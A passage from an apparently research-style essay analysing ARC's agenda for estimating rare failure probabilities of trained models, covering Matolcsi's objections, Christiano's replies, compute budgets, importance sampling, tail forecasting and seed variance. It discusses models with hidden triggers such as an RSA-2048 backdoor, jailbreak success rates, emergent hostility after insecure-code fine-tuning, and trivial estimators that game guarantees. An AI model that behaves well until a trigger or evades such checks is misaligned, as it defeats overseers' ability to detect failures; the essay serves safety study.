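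ARC concedes part of this. It expects that explanations may be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves, and it lets G accept some of E's claims without checking them. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano agrees that ARC will need machine learning to describe real-world inputs, and that it will matter how well those descriptions generalise. He wants to keep that learning separate from the analysis of the model, which he thinks should be mechanistic.

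The separation answers part of the objection. An explanation takes no actions and affects only the number that G outputs. Training selects a model's weights for behaviour that looks good to people, which can favour a deceptive model, but π need not be selected this way.

The rest of the answer depends on how E chooses π. If E adjusts π until G's estimates agree with test results, π is a learned predictor that may miss a hidden trigger, so the objection holds. The objection is much weaker when a known formula produces π, as with the Hermite tensors, or when G can check π, as with a compression. ARC has neither such a formula nor such a check for deep trained networks, which are the most important case, so the objection still applies to them.

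### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's reply

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, published a series of posts later that year explaining why he doubted the agenda. One objection concerns what an explanation should include. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data does, and nothing inside the model explains it further. But if an estimator is allowed to accept that without explanation, it might also accept without explanation that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, which is the claim that needs testing.

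Matolcsi also did not see how E should allocate its limited compute. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. If E searched for the deepest explanation of both facts, it could use up its compute working out the law of gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

ARC usually answered at the time that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model, or gradient descent, "knows". In his post on low probability estimation, Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what this meant. He asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. Many unlikely stories could lead to that output, and it isn't clear that gradient descent has "learned" their total probability in any sense.

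Christiano, who had returned to ARC, replied in 2026 that a purely computational system contains no brute facts. For example, if a chess network plays a known opponent, a mechanistic estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers the network's chance of winning, and predict it more accurately than playing out a set of games would. He allows brute facts only in the description of data from an unknown source. Even there, E should favor simple facts, and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

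He also dropped the idea that E must choose which behaviours to explain. π should capture all the structure the model has learned, and G handles unstructured details by spending more time on the question. This answers Matolcsi's complaint that the goal was undefined, at least for purely computational systems. ARC can now test an estimator against sampling and see whether it fails, without deciding what gradient descent "knows". But the new goal is harder to reach, as Christiano acknowledges, because E must find all the learned structure within its budget. ARC had previously hoped that finding the important parts would be enough.

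For real-world data, Christiano accepts that the problem of choosing remains. He proposes learning the facts about the data needed to predict the model's loss, since the model learned by reducing that loss. These facts should cover at least everything the model could have learned about its environment.

That may still leave out facts that determine how often the model fails. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, all at once. As with the three one-in-a-million conditions, the failure probability could be far higher than it would be if the traits were independent. But here the correlation is a fact about the world, and the training loss might hardly depend on it. Christiano's reply gives no way to find such a correlation, and he says ARC has put less work into this area.

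The reply doesn't deal with triggers that nobody can produce, either. Matolcsi repeats an example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor yet. Inputs drawn from a distribution that developers can sample will almost never include the factors, so the estimated failure probability will be too small to guide training. Hilton has suggested defining some distributions implicitly, by a property that their inputs must have. The estimator could then assume that the input contains the factors, without anyone knowing them. It would still need an explanation that covers what the model does next, and Matolcsi knew of no worked-out solution.

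Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious agenda works at about zero. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of working before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's own work obsolete. He also thinks that if the agenda is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Matolcsi also pointed out that E is supposed to follow training from the beginning, but a company may build its new models by further training an old one. In his understanding, ARC thought this problem could be fatal and might require asking the company to train a new model from scratch. If the company has kept the original code, data and seed, and can reproduce the run exactly, a replay would be enough, because E could study the history of the weights actually in use. Without those records, a fresh run would give E the complete history of a different model.

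## Limiting the estimator's cost relative to training compute

ARC is willing to use as much compute to explain a model as to train it. A developer could instead use that compute to run ordinary tests on sampled inputs, which require neither a transcript nor an explanation. If a training-relative guarantee is no stronger than what those tests could establish, sampling alone can meet it.

### What the compute of a training run buys in tests

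Training a network of N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Running the finished network costs a third as much per token, so the same compute would run it on 3D tokens. If each test uses L tokens, the developer can afford 3D/L tests. When none of them finds a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure probability of

3 ÷ (3D/L) = L/D.

The size of the network cancels out, so the bound depends only on the length of a test and the amount of training data.

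Training a network with 10¹¹ weights on 10¹⁴ tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The same compute is enough for 3 × 10¹¹ tests of 1,000 tokens each, which would give a bound of 10⁻¹¹ on the failure probability. Testing an AI agent on long tasks takes more compute per test, and at a million tokens per task the bound weakens to 10⁻⁸.

These figures leave out the compute used by the catastrophe detector. If the detector uses r times as much compute as the model on each test, the bound becomes (1 + r)L/D. ARC suggests building the detector out of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate each output, and an investigation could easily use far more compute than generating the output did. The table shows the effect for tests of 1,000 tokens.

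| Compute available | Tests, free detector | 95% bound | Tests, detector 99 times the model's cost | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% of training | 3 × 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

A filter that uses little compute and sends only suspicious outputs to the more compute-intensive detector would recover most of the lost tests, provided it never discards a catastrophic output. Counting operations also somewhat understates the time testing takes relative to training, because chips are less efficient at generating text one token at a time than at processing large batches of training data.

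Testing can estimate a failure probability as well as set an upper bound on it. A sampler needs about 11 failures for a typical error of 30%, so with 3 × 10¹¹ tests it can be that accurate for any failure probability above roughly 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Suppose a proposed guarantee requires 30% accuracy for probabilities down to one in a billion, and the estimator uses as much compute as training. If detecting failures takes little compute, the developer would do better to run the tests and ignore the transcript.

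A better estimator would still be useful below that level. A model that answers a billion queries a day and fails on one in 10¹¹ would cause a catastrophe about every 100 days. The calculation also applies only to inputs that a developer can sample, which excludes a trigger that nobody can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling can estimate lower failure probabilities than plain tests can, if someone knows how to make the failure more common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by building an unsafe version of the chatbot under test. For a fixed query, they estimated how often the original chatbot's randomly sampled answers would be harmful.

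The unsafe version is the original model with an adjustment added to its internal activity as it writes. The adjustment is a multiple of the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. The altered model gives harmful answers more often, so each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An automatic search chooses how strongly to alter the model, how much to mix the original model's predictions back in, and after how many tokens to switch back to the original entirely.

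Tests on 313 harmful requests showed the need for many samples. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one. On tests of misuse and misalignment, importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, where brute-force sampling would usually find no harmful answer.

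The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in answers. The method needs the probability of each answer under both models, which roughly doubles the cost of generating it. The judge costs extra too. For tests of sycophancy and hallucination in models with seven or eight billion weights, Angell and colleagues used a judge with 120 billion and had it score each answer twice. (That judge uses only about five billion of its weights on any one token, so its size exaggerates its cost.)

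If the net gain stayed at a factor of ten, a compute budget the size of training's would give a bound of about 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹¹. The gain could be much larger for rarer failures, as long as the altered model commits them. If it doesn't, importance sampling finds no failures and the estimate is zero. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the altered distribution has to cover every region where failures occur, and that building one usually requires the information the method is supposed to supply.

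Some estimates are also far too small for anyone to have checked. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². The brute-force comparison used 10,000 answers, too few to distinguish that figure from zero. Among 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of the same request, the highest estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high. A low estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe across the distribution of queries it will receive.

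Wu and Hilton's experiments on small transformers varied the inputs rather than the outputs, and gave each method the same number of runs per target token. Their results show how much it matters how compute is counted. Two of the methods are importance samplers. One adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the network's internal activity just before the output into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines them in every possible way, without searching for failures. This turns about 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

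The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant (in place of plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

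None of these is very accurate. An estimate 11 times too high, or 3.8 times too low, would have a loss of about 1.48.

The importance samplers need new runs for each target token, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the same runs for all 256. It used about 65,000 runs in total, and each importance sampler used at least 17 million. If every method had been limited to 65,000 runs, an importance sampler would have had only 256 per target, and the ranking might well have reversed. But extra compute would not make the decomposition the best method, because its accuracy levelled off with many more samples and was still worse than importance sampling. It levelled off because the two parts that the method treats as independent are not really independent.

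### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A developer can also run far fewer tests and extrapolate. A query that has never produced a harmful output still has some probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each query in a small test set and uses the highest values to predict the highest probabilities in a much larger set.

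The prediction relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. A query's score is −log(−log p), where p is its probability of producing the harmful output. For many distributions, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and if the line holds, it will shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

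Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

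Most of these experiments took little compute because the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. Counting harmful answers in any wording took much more compute. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and 500 per query when too few of the queries for a substance had produced a harmful answer. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed the later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries.

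ARC's rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour would forbid this method. Schwarzer and Niekum analyse the forecast's error and find that it tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer mistake. The danger is that it can underestimate the risk when the test set happens to contain no examples of a rare kind of input that often causes failures.

One of their examples is a program that moves through a small grid and has to avoid traps. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps and the rest have none. A test set of 96 layouts has about an 86% chance of containing no layouts with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. In another example, a language model has to keep a password secret. The forecast chance of a leak on the worst prompt, converted from their scores, was 35%, while the true chance was 93%.

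To fix this, they fine-tune the model until the forecasts are accurate. The training loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual scores of the worst cases, and they discard any gradient that would make a case riskier. For a language model with 0.6 billion weights, this reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold and the chance of the worst prompt succeeding by a factor of about 10^40.

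Under a training-relative guarantee, this fine-tuning would count as part of the training process T. A developer can therefore make a guarantee easier to meet by changing how the model is trained, without improving the estimator. This would make the model safer if it worked on hidden triggers. But the fine-tuning data included the dangerous kind of prompt (six among 1,870 for each password), and a developer couldn't include a trigger that nobody has found.

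### What each kind of limit would exclude

The obvious way to rule out uninformative estimators is to cap their compute. The comparison below lists five possible caps and, for each, an uninformative method it would still allow and a useful one it would exclude. The comparison is not ARC's, but it follows from the definitions and uses the same example network.

| Limit on the estimator | Uninformative method still allowed | Useful method excluded |
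|---|---|---|
| As much compute as training | A replay that records nothing | A vote among 922 retrained models |
| 1% of training compute | Training a stand-in a tenth of the size | Reading every calculation in the training trace |
| At each update, as much compute as the update, and memory for a few copies of the weights | A fresh run in parallel | Methods that start from the finished model |
| An explanation as long as the weights, and n runs per query | Answering zero whenever p is below 1/(n + 1) | Checking the explanation's claims |
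| As much compute as training, shared among all calls | One stored answer for every call | A long search for failures at every call |

ARC limits the estimator to **as much compute as training**, up to a constant factor. ARC expects the same idea to hold for other resources, so if training had limited memory, an explaining algorithm with the same memory could still find an adequate explanation. With a budget of 100% of training compute, a fresh run would leave nothing for testing the new model. With 200%, the developer could test the new model 3 × 10¹¹ times, or skip the fresh run and test the deployed model 6 × 10¹¹ times. A fresh run is a poor use of compute for estimating one particular model's failure probability. It makes sense only if the developer can reuse the answer for many models from the same process.

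ARC's conjecture allows a different explaining algorithm E for each training process T, and it limits how long E runs but not how much work went into finding E. Someone could run T 1,000 times, measure the average failure probability of the resulting models, and then write an E that just prints that number. This E would finish almost instantly, so it would meet the limit however small a multiple of training compute the limit allowed.

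Whether the stored average is accurate enough depends on how much failure rates vary between seeds. An average of one in 1,000 with a typical variation of 10% meets the error condition until n reaches about 100,000, just as it did when the variation was between contexts. If one seed in 100 gives a model that fails on 1% of inputs and the rest never fail, the stored average meets the condition only up to n = 100. To keep E from relying on a stored average, the conjecture could require a single E that works for every T and takes T's code as an input, or it could count the compute used to develop E.

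Limiting E to 1% of training compute rules out both a full replay and a full-sized fresh run. E can still use plain tests for failure probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. It can also train a network with a tenth of the weights on a tenth of the data, since training compute is proportional to weights times tokens.

Limiting the estimator to 1% of training compute would exclude useful methods that need every calculation in the training run, as an explaining algorithm for ARC's test problem with one trained layer may. A method that needs only the successive weights takes much less compute. If each update uses ten million tokens, training takes 60 million operations per weight at every update, so the limit still allows the estimator 600,000. The limit would therefore be a problem only for explanations that depend on the effects of individual training examples.

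ARC pictures E working in parallel with T. A limit at every update enforces this by giving E a share of compute that it cannot save for later. This severely restricts plain sampling, because the final weights exist only after the last update. At ten million tokens per update, E's share for that update is enough for about 30,000 tests, which give a bound of 10⁻⁴. E ran many more tests before then, but on earlier weights. Using those results means assuming that the failure rate hardly changed afterwards, which is a bad assumption for a behaviour that appears late in training.

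If E is allowed as much compute as each update takes, it could still train a second model alongside the first. Allowing half as much would prevent E from training a second model of full size. But either limit rules out methods that begin when training ends, including REPLAY, which works backwards through the run, and the relearning defences, which use the finished model to label their training data. Lengthy analysis of the finished weights is also ruled out. Forbidding this would be strange, since for ARC's network with one trained layer it can take less compute than training did.

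ARC's conjecture already caps both the explanation and each query, which prevents the estimator from rerunning training to answer a query. With n = 10,000 and inputs of 1,000 tokens, a query takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and 30 million queries use as much compute as the training run. Plain sampling and the zero estimator both fit within the caps, but checking an explanation's claims would probably exceed them.

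### An estimator that runs during training

The last row of the table matters most for ARC's plans, because the developer in ARC's pipeline optimises the model against the estimate and so needs a new estimate whenever the weights have changed noticeably.

The example network trains for ten million updates of ten million tokens each. Suppose the developer calls the estimator 10,000 times at regular intervals. An estimator that did a full new run for each call would use the compute of 10,000 training runs. One that replayed training only up to the current update would use about 5,000, since the average replay is half as long. Neither is remotely feasible. If all the calls together may use as much compute as training, each gets 6 × 10²¹ operations. That is enough to train a network with a hundredth of the weights on a hundredth of the data, or to run 30 million tests for a bound of 10⁻⁷.

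An estimator that saves its intermediate results between calls avoids this problem because it needs to follow each stretch of training only once. All 10,000 calls together then need at most one replay, and none if the estimator runs alongside the original training. A limit on total compute across calls therefore separates ARC's idea of updating an explanation step by step from repeated retraining, without relying on the undefined word "mechanistic".

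Limiting the estimator's compute doesn't stop it from retraining once and giving the same answer 10,000 times, although a constant answer gives optimisation no signal. Importance sampling is a more serious competitor to a mechanistic estimator. Wu and Hilton observe that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them. This is ordinary adversarial training, which developers already use. A mechanistic estimator would have to improve on what adversarial training achieves with 30 million tests per call, or detect failures that no search finds.

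### Charging for the explanation

ARC's error condition compares the estimator G with a sampler that makes n runs. But G also has the explanation, and producing it may have taken as much compute as training. A fairer comparison would give the sampler the same extra compute.

The size of this correction depends on how many questions G is used to answer. For q questions about different contexts, the sampler could use E's compute to run another 3 × 10¹¹/q tests per question. Suppose n is 10,000. With three billion questions, the sampler gets 10,100 tests for each, which is hardly an improvement. With 30 million questions, it gets 20,000. With a single question, such as the overall failure probability, it gets 3 × 10¹¹, and the permitted squared error shrinks by a factor of 30 million. An explanation that takes as much compute as training is therefore easy to justify for an estimator in constant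 use, but hard to justify for one number unless that number is too small to estimate by testing.

A cap on compute can exclude wasteful methods such as repeated retraining, but it can't exclude an estimator that always answers zero, which takes no compute. To exclude such trivial methods, the guarantee also needs an accuracy requirement that the best known sampling method cannot meet with the total compute used to develop and run E. For the example network and a detector that takes little compute, E would have to be usefully accurate for probabilities below about 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻¹², or for failures that no search can find. The requirement would have to use relative or logarithmic error.

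### The precedent of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning researchers have worked for years with a definition that retraining satisfies. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model, for example because someone has asked a company to delete their records. The strict definition requires the resulting models to have the same probability distribution as models trained without those data. Retraining without the data meets this definition exactly, and researchers don't consider that a loophole, because a model trained without the records is what the person asked for. Their objection to retraining is the amount of compute it takes, so they judge other methods by how much compute they save.

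SISA training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed, saves compute by preparing for deletions. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint saved before that record was added and retrains only that shard's model from there. In their experiments, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast. The checkpoints are a training transcript that lets the developer replay part of training with less compute than a full rerun.

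Certified removal, developed by Guo and colleagues, instead relaxes the definition of removing data from a model. The probability of any outcome after removal must be within a factor of e^ε of its probability after retraining without the data, where ε is a small number fixed in advance. For simple models such as linear classifiers, one corrective step on the weights is enough if the developer added suitable noise during training. The tolerance sets a definite target for methods that use less compute than retraining, as the error condition does in ARC's conjecture.

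Thudi and colleagues found in 2022 that the finished weights alone cannot show whether a model has unlearned a record. Training runs on different data can produce weights so similar that a checker who allows for hardware noise would accept either history. A company could then leave its model untouched, present a history that omits the deleted record, and claim to have unlearned it. This would satisfy a definition of unlearning based only on the weights, much as answering zero can satisfy a bound on squared error. They concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, and that only an audit of the procedure can establish it.

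A failure probability is different in this respect, because it depends on the model's weights and not on how they were trained. Retraining also plays a different role. In unlearning, the user wants the retrained model, so a way to get it with less compute is valuable. For someone estimating how often a deployed model fails, using less compute for a fresh training run doesn't make the run more informative.

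## What the guarantee says about the deployed weights

If a developer can rerun training, an estimator could ignore the deployed weights, train K new models from new seeds and report their average failure probability. This number describes the training process, but the developer releases only one model, whose failure probability may be far from the average. ARC wants its accuracy guarantees to hold "on average over the randomness of training". Such a guarantee is less informative about a particular model when failure probabilities vary more between models.

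### The error of an average over fresh runs

ARC's posts don't analyse this estimator, but its error is easy to work out. Let p be the deployed model's failure probability. The new models come from the same process with independent seeds, so their failure probabilities have the same mean and the same variance, Var(p). To be generous to the estimator, assume that it knows each new model's failure probability exactly. The average of K such values has variance Var(p)/K, and it is independent of the deployed model's value, which has variance Var(p). The expected squared difference between them is the sum of the two variances:

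Var(p) + Var(p)/K = Var(p) · (1 + 1/K).

Extra runs reduce only the 1/K term. Even with infinitely many runs, the error is still Var(p), because the other models don't reveal whether the deployed one is above or below the average.

Condition 2 of the train-and-explain conjecture allows an error equal to the mean output variance divided by n. With a single context, the output variance of one model is p(1 − p), so the fresh-run average passes when

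Var(p) · (1 + 1/K) ≤ (mean of p(1 − p) over runs) / n.

The left side depends on how much the models differ, and the right side on how much one model's outputs vary across inputs. If every run leads to the same failure probability, Var(p) is zero, so an exact average passes for every n and also equals the deployed model's failure probability. A fault that all runs share is therefore not a problem for this estimator, although it defeats a defender who relearns the model.

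### One bad run in a hundred

Suppose 1% of runs produce a model with p = 10⁻³ and the rest produce models that never fail. The mean failure probability is 10⁻⁵, the variance across runs is 9.9 × 10⁻⁹, and the mean output variance is 9.99 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing the mean output variance by the variance across runs gives 1,009. The average over many fresh runs therefore passes up to about n = 1,000 and fails beyond that.

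The fresh runs contribute almost nothing to this result. An estimator that always answers zero has an expected squared error of 10⁻⁸, so it passes up to n = 999. The fresh-run average, even with every run measured perfectly, has a smaller error only if Var(p)/K is below the square of the mean. Here the two errors are equal at 99 runs, so the average does better only with more than 99.

At n = 10,000, neither method passes, and to pass, an estimator has to distinguish most of the bad models from the good ones. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative can exceed a given value in at most a share of cases equal to its mean divided by that value. The guarantee caps the mean squared error at about 10⁻⁹. An estimate that is wrong by more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ has a squared error above 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so at most 0.4% of runs can have one. Bad runs make up 1% of all runs, so the estimator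 must report at least 5 × 10⁻⁴ for at least 60% of them.

The requirement is stricter for an estimator that outputs zero whenever it misses a bad model. Each miss then has a squared error of 10⁻⁶, and the estimator can miss no more than about 10% of the bad models. This limit doesn't depend on how rare bad runs are. If only one run in a million were bad, the permitted error and the error from missing bad models would shrink in the same proportion, so the estimator would still have to detect about 90% of the bad models.

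Plain sampling does better than this minimum. In 10,000 tests, a bad model fails ten times on average, and sampling would give an estimate below 5 × 10⁻⁴ for only about 3% of bad models. The guarantee allows such estimates for up to 40% of them, because it limits the average squared error rather than the chance of overlooking a bad model.

A developer that gets an estimate below 5 × 10⁻⁴ can still conclude that the chance its own model is bad has fallen from 1% to at most about 0.4%. The guarantee at n = 10,000 would not support any such conclusion if bad models failed on one input in a million, because an estimator that answered zero for every model would meet the guarantee until n reached about a million.

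The calculation treats the deployed model as a random draw from the training process. A developer may instead train ten models and release the one with the best test score. If the fault improves that score, the chance of releasing a bad model rises from 1% to 9.6%. The expected squared error for the released model can be up to ten times what the guarantee allows for a random one. The developer can avoid this problem by counting the selection as part of the training algorithm T, which then trains ten models and outputs the best. The explaining algorithm E then gets ten runs' worth of compute and can observe the selection, much as it would observe the search for an extreme candidate.

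A guarantee for every set of weights would be stronger. The original matching sampling principle has this form, and ARC notes that it is the special case of train-and-explain in which T and E both have unlimited computing power, so that T can pick the worst weights and E the most helpful explanation. The conjecture also covers a single model without requiring unlimited computing power, because it applies to every T, including a program that ignores its seed and prints the deployed weights. For that program, the average is over one model. But E may be different for every T, so E could print an explanation already written into it. The conjecture would then establish that the deployed weights have a good explanation without giving the developer a way to find it.

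### Swapping the weights

A developer can test whether an estimator uses the deployed model at all by replacing that model's weights and record with those of another model from the same training process, then rerunning the estimator with the same random choices. The estimate will not change if the estimator averages over fresh training runs, returns a stored constant, or always answers zero. ARC's posts don't include this test.

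The record has to change together with the weights, because an estimator might recover the weights by replaying the record, without reading the copy it receives. Swapping only the weights instead tests whether the estimator detects the mismatch with the record.

A different estimate for the second model is not enough to pass. An estimator could add a tiny number calculated from a scrambled version of the weights, and its answer would change for every model without becoming more accurate. The developer therefore needs models whose failure probabilities it knows, and can compare two errors:

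- the squared difference between each estimate and the true value for the same model
- the squared difference between each estimate and the true value for a different model

On average, the mismatched error exceeds the matched error by twice the covariance between the estimates and the true values. This difference is zero for a fresh-run average, with or without meaningless variation added. For a perfect estimator it is 2·Var(p), or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the example with one bad run in a hundred.

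Condition 2 sets a similar standard once n is large enough. In the same example, an estimator that meets the guarantee at n = 10,000 must account for at least 90% of the variance in failure probability between runs, while one that meets it at n = 1,000 need not account for any.

An unchanged estimate can also be correct. The attacker's program in the obfuscation theorem gives every model the same failure probability, so a good estimator should return the same estimate for all of them. The test works only on models whose failure probabilities differ. A developer could create such models by planting failures of known frequency, but an estimator that detects a planted failure might not detect one that arose on its own.

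### How much runs differ

For ordinary image classifiers, the average error rate over runs is a very good estimate of a single run's error rate. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. Almost all of this difference was due to chance on those particular images. When Jordan divided the test images into two halves, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other. He estimated that the true error rate, measured over all possible images of this kind, has a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points between runs. For ImageNet, with 1,000 runs, the estimate was 0.034.

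The overall rate is stable because a network's mistakes on different images are almost independent. About 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 22.0% of networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Such mistakes average out over a large set of images. Failures caused by a hidden trigger would not, because every input containing the trigger would fail in a bad run and none would fail in a good one.

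Jordan also found exceptions. On sketches, which look unlike the photographs in the training data, the standard deviation of the ImageNet models was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. When he fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large on a small task, which is notoriously unstable, the standard deviation was 2.08 points.

Safety behaviour in language models varies more. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 75 small models of a billion weights each, three for each of 25 training data sets. The three models for each data set differed only in their pretraining seed. The researchers safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which made 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past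 a model's refusals.

The data set accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall rate at which models answered instead of refusing. Seeds accounted for the rest, with 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the order of the safety training. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its data set by 3.44 percentage points.

Which jailbreaks worked depended mainly on the pretraining run. The researchers correlated the success rates of individual prompts between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run. A new pretraining seed lowered it to 0.811, and different training data lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data. In ARC's terms, an average over fresh training runs might give a tolerable overall failure rate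 but be wrong about individual contexts.

In image generators, the spread can change a lot with the training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe outputs, trained five models on data that included 1.21% unsafe images and five on data with none. It attributes 6% of the variance in the rate of unsafe outputs to the training seed for the models trained with unsafe images, and 55% for those trained without them.

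For each of these experiments, the formula for the fresh-run average gives the largest n at which an exact average would still meet condition 2. The papers do not include this calculation, and the figures for image generators are especially rough because they are based on five seeds.

| Failure | Average rate | Standard deviation between runs, in percentage points | Largest n at which the average passes |
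|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error on CIFAR-10 (Jordan) | 5.6% | 0.033 | 480,000 |
| Unsafe images, some unsafe training data (*No Safe Dose*) | 21.8% | 0.16 | 67,000 |
| Unsafe images, no unsafe training data (*No Safe Dose*) | 17.8% | 2.0 | 370 |
| Answering a jailbreak (Chang and colleagues) | 52.8% | 3.44 | 210 |

Knowing the average error rate of other CIFAR-10 classifiers is as useful as testing the deployed one on 480,000 images. For jailbreaks, a few hundred tests of the deployed model are more informative than any number of fresh runs. (The 52.8% comes from an automatic judge that misses many refusals. After checking its labels by hand, Chang and colleagues put the true rate at about 28%.)

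The spread can be much larger after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct solutions. Across the 20 runs, the share of puzzles it solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate was 63%, so a developer who assumed that figure for its own model could be wrong by more than 35 points.

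Feng and colleagues conclude from a control experiment that behaviour varies most where training constrains it least, which may explain why the two rates behaved so differently. They taught the model the phrase "Thanks for the question." without any rule about when to use it, and after reinforcement learning its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning.

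Two other results are harder to interpret. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, to see whether they would become hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions. Two models did with both seeds. Three more did to a statistically significant degree with only one seed, but they also moved in the harmful direction with the other, so the difference between seeds may be smaller than it appears. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports very similar results from five repeated fine-tuning runs, but any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their training documents, which would make them more alike than independent runs.

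### Failures too rare for these experiments

All of these experiments concern common behaviour. The rarest failure in the table occurs on about one input in 18, and a small spread in common errors does not imply a small spread in rare ones.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model fails whenever an internal score exceeds a threshold, and the scores follow a bell curve. If a new seed raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, a failure rate of 5.6% falls to 1.8%, about a third as high, while a rate of one in a million falls to about one in 13 million. The relative change is much larger when failures are rare, so an average failure rate over runs would come mostly from the few runs with the lowest thresholds.

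The experiments also include too few runs to find rare kinds of model. If none of the runs has a certain fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with that fault is 26% for ten runs, 14% for 20 and 4% for 75, by the same formula as for failure-free tests. A developer needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad run when 1% are bad. Jordan's 60,000 runs are an exception, but they are of small image classifiers.

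Unusual runs do occur. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, although any two models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers, and they were the only runs in which the training loss suddenly jumped. A developer would probably notice such a jump in its training record, but a run that acquired a hidden trigger might leave no such sign.

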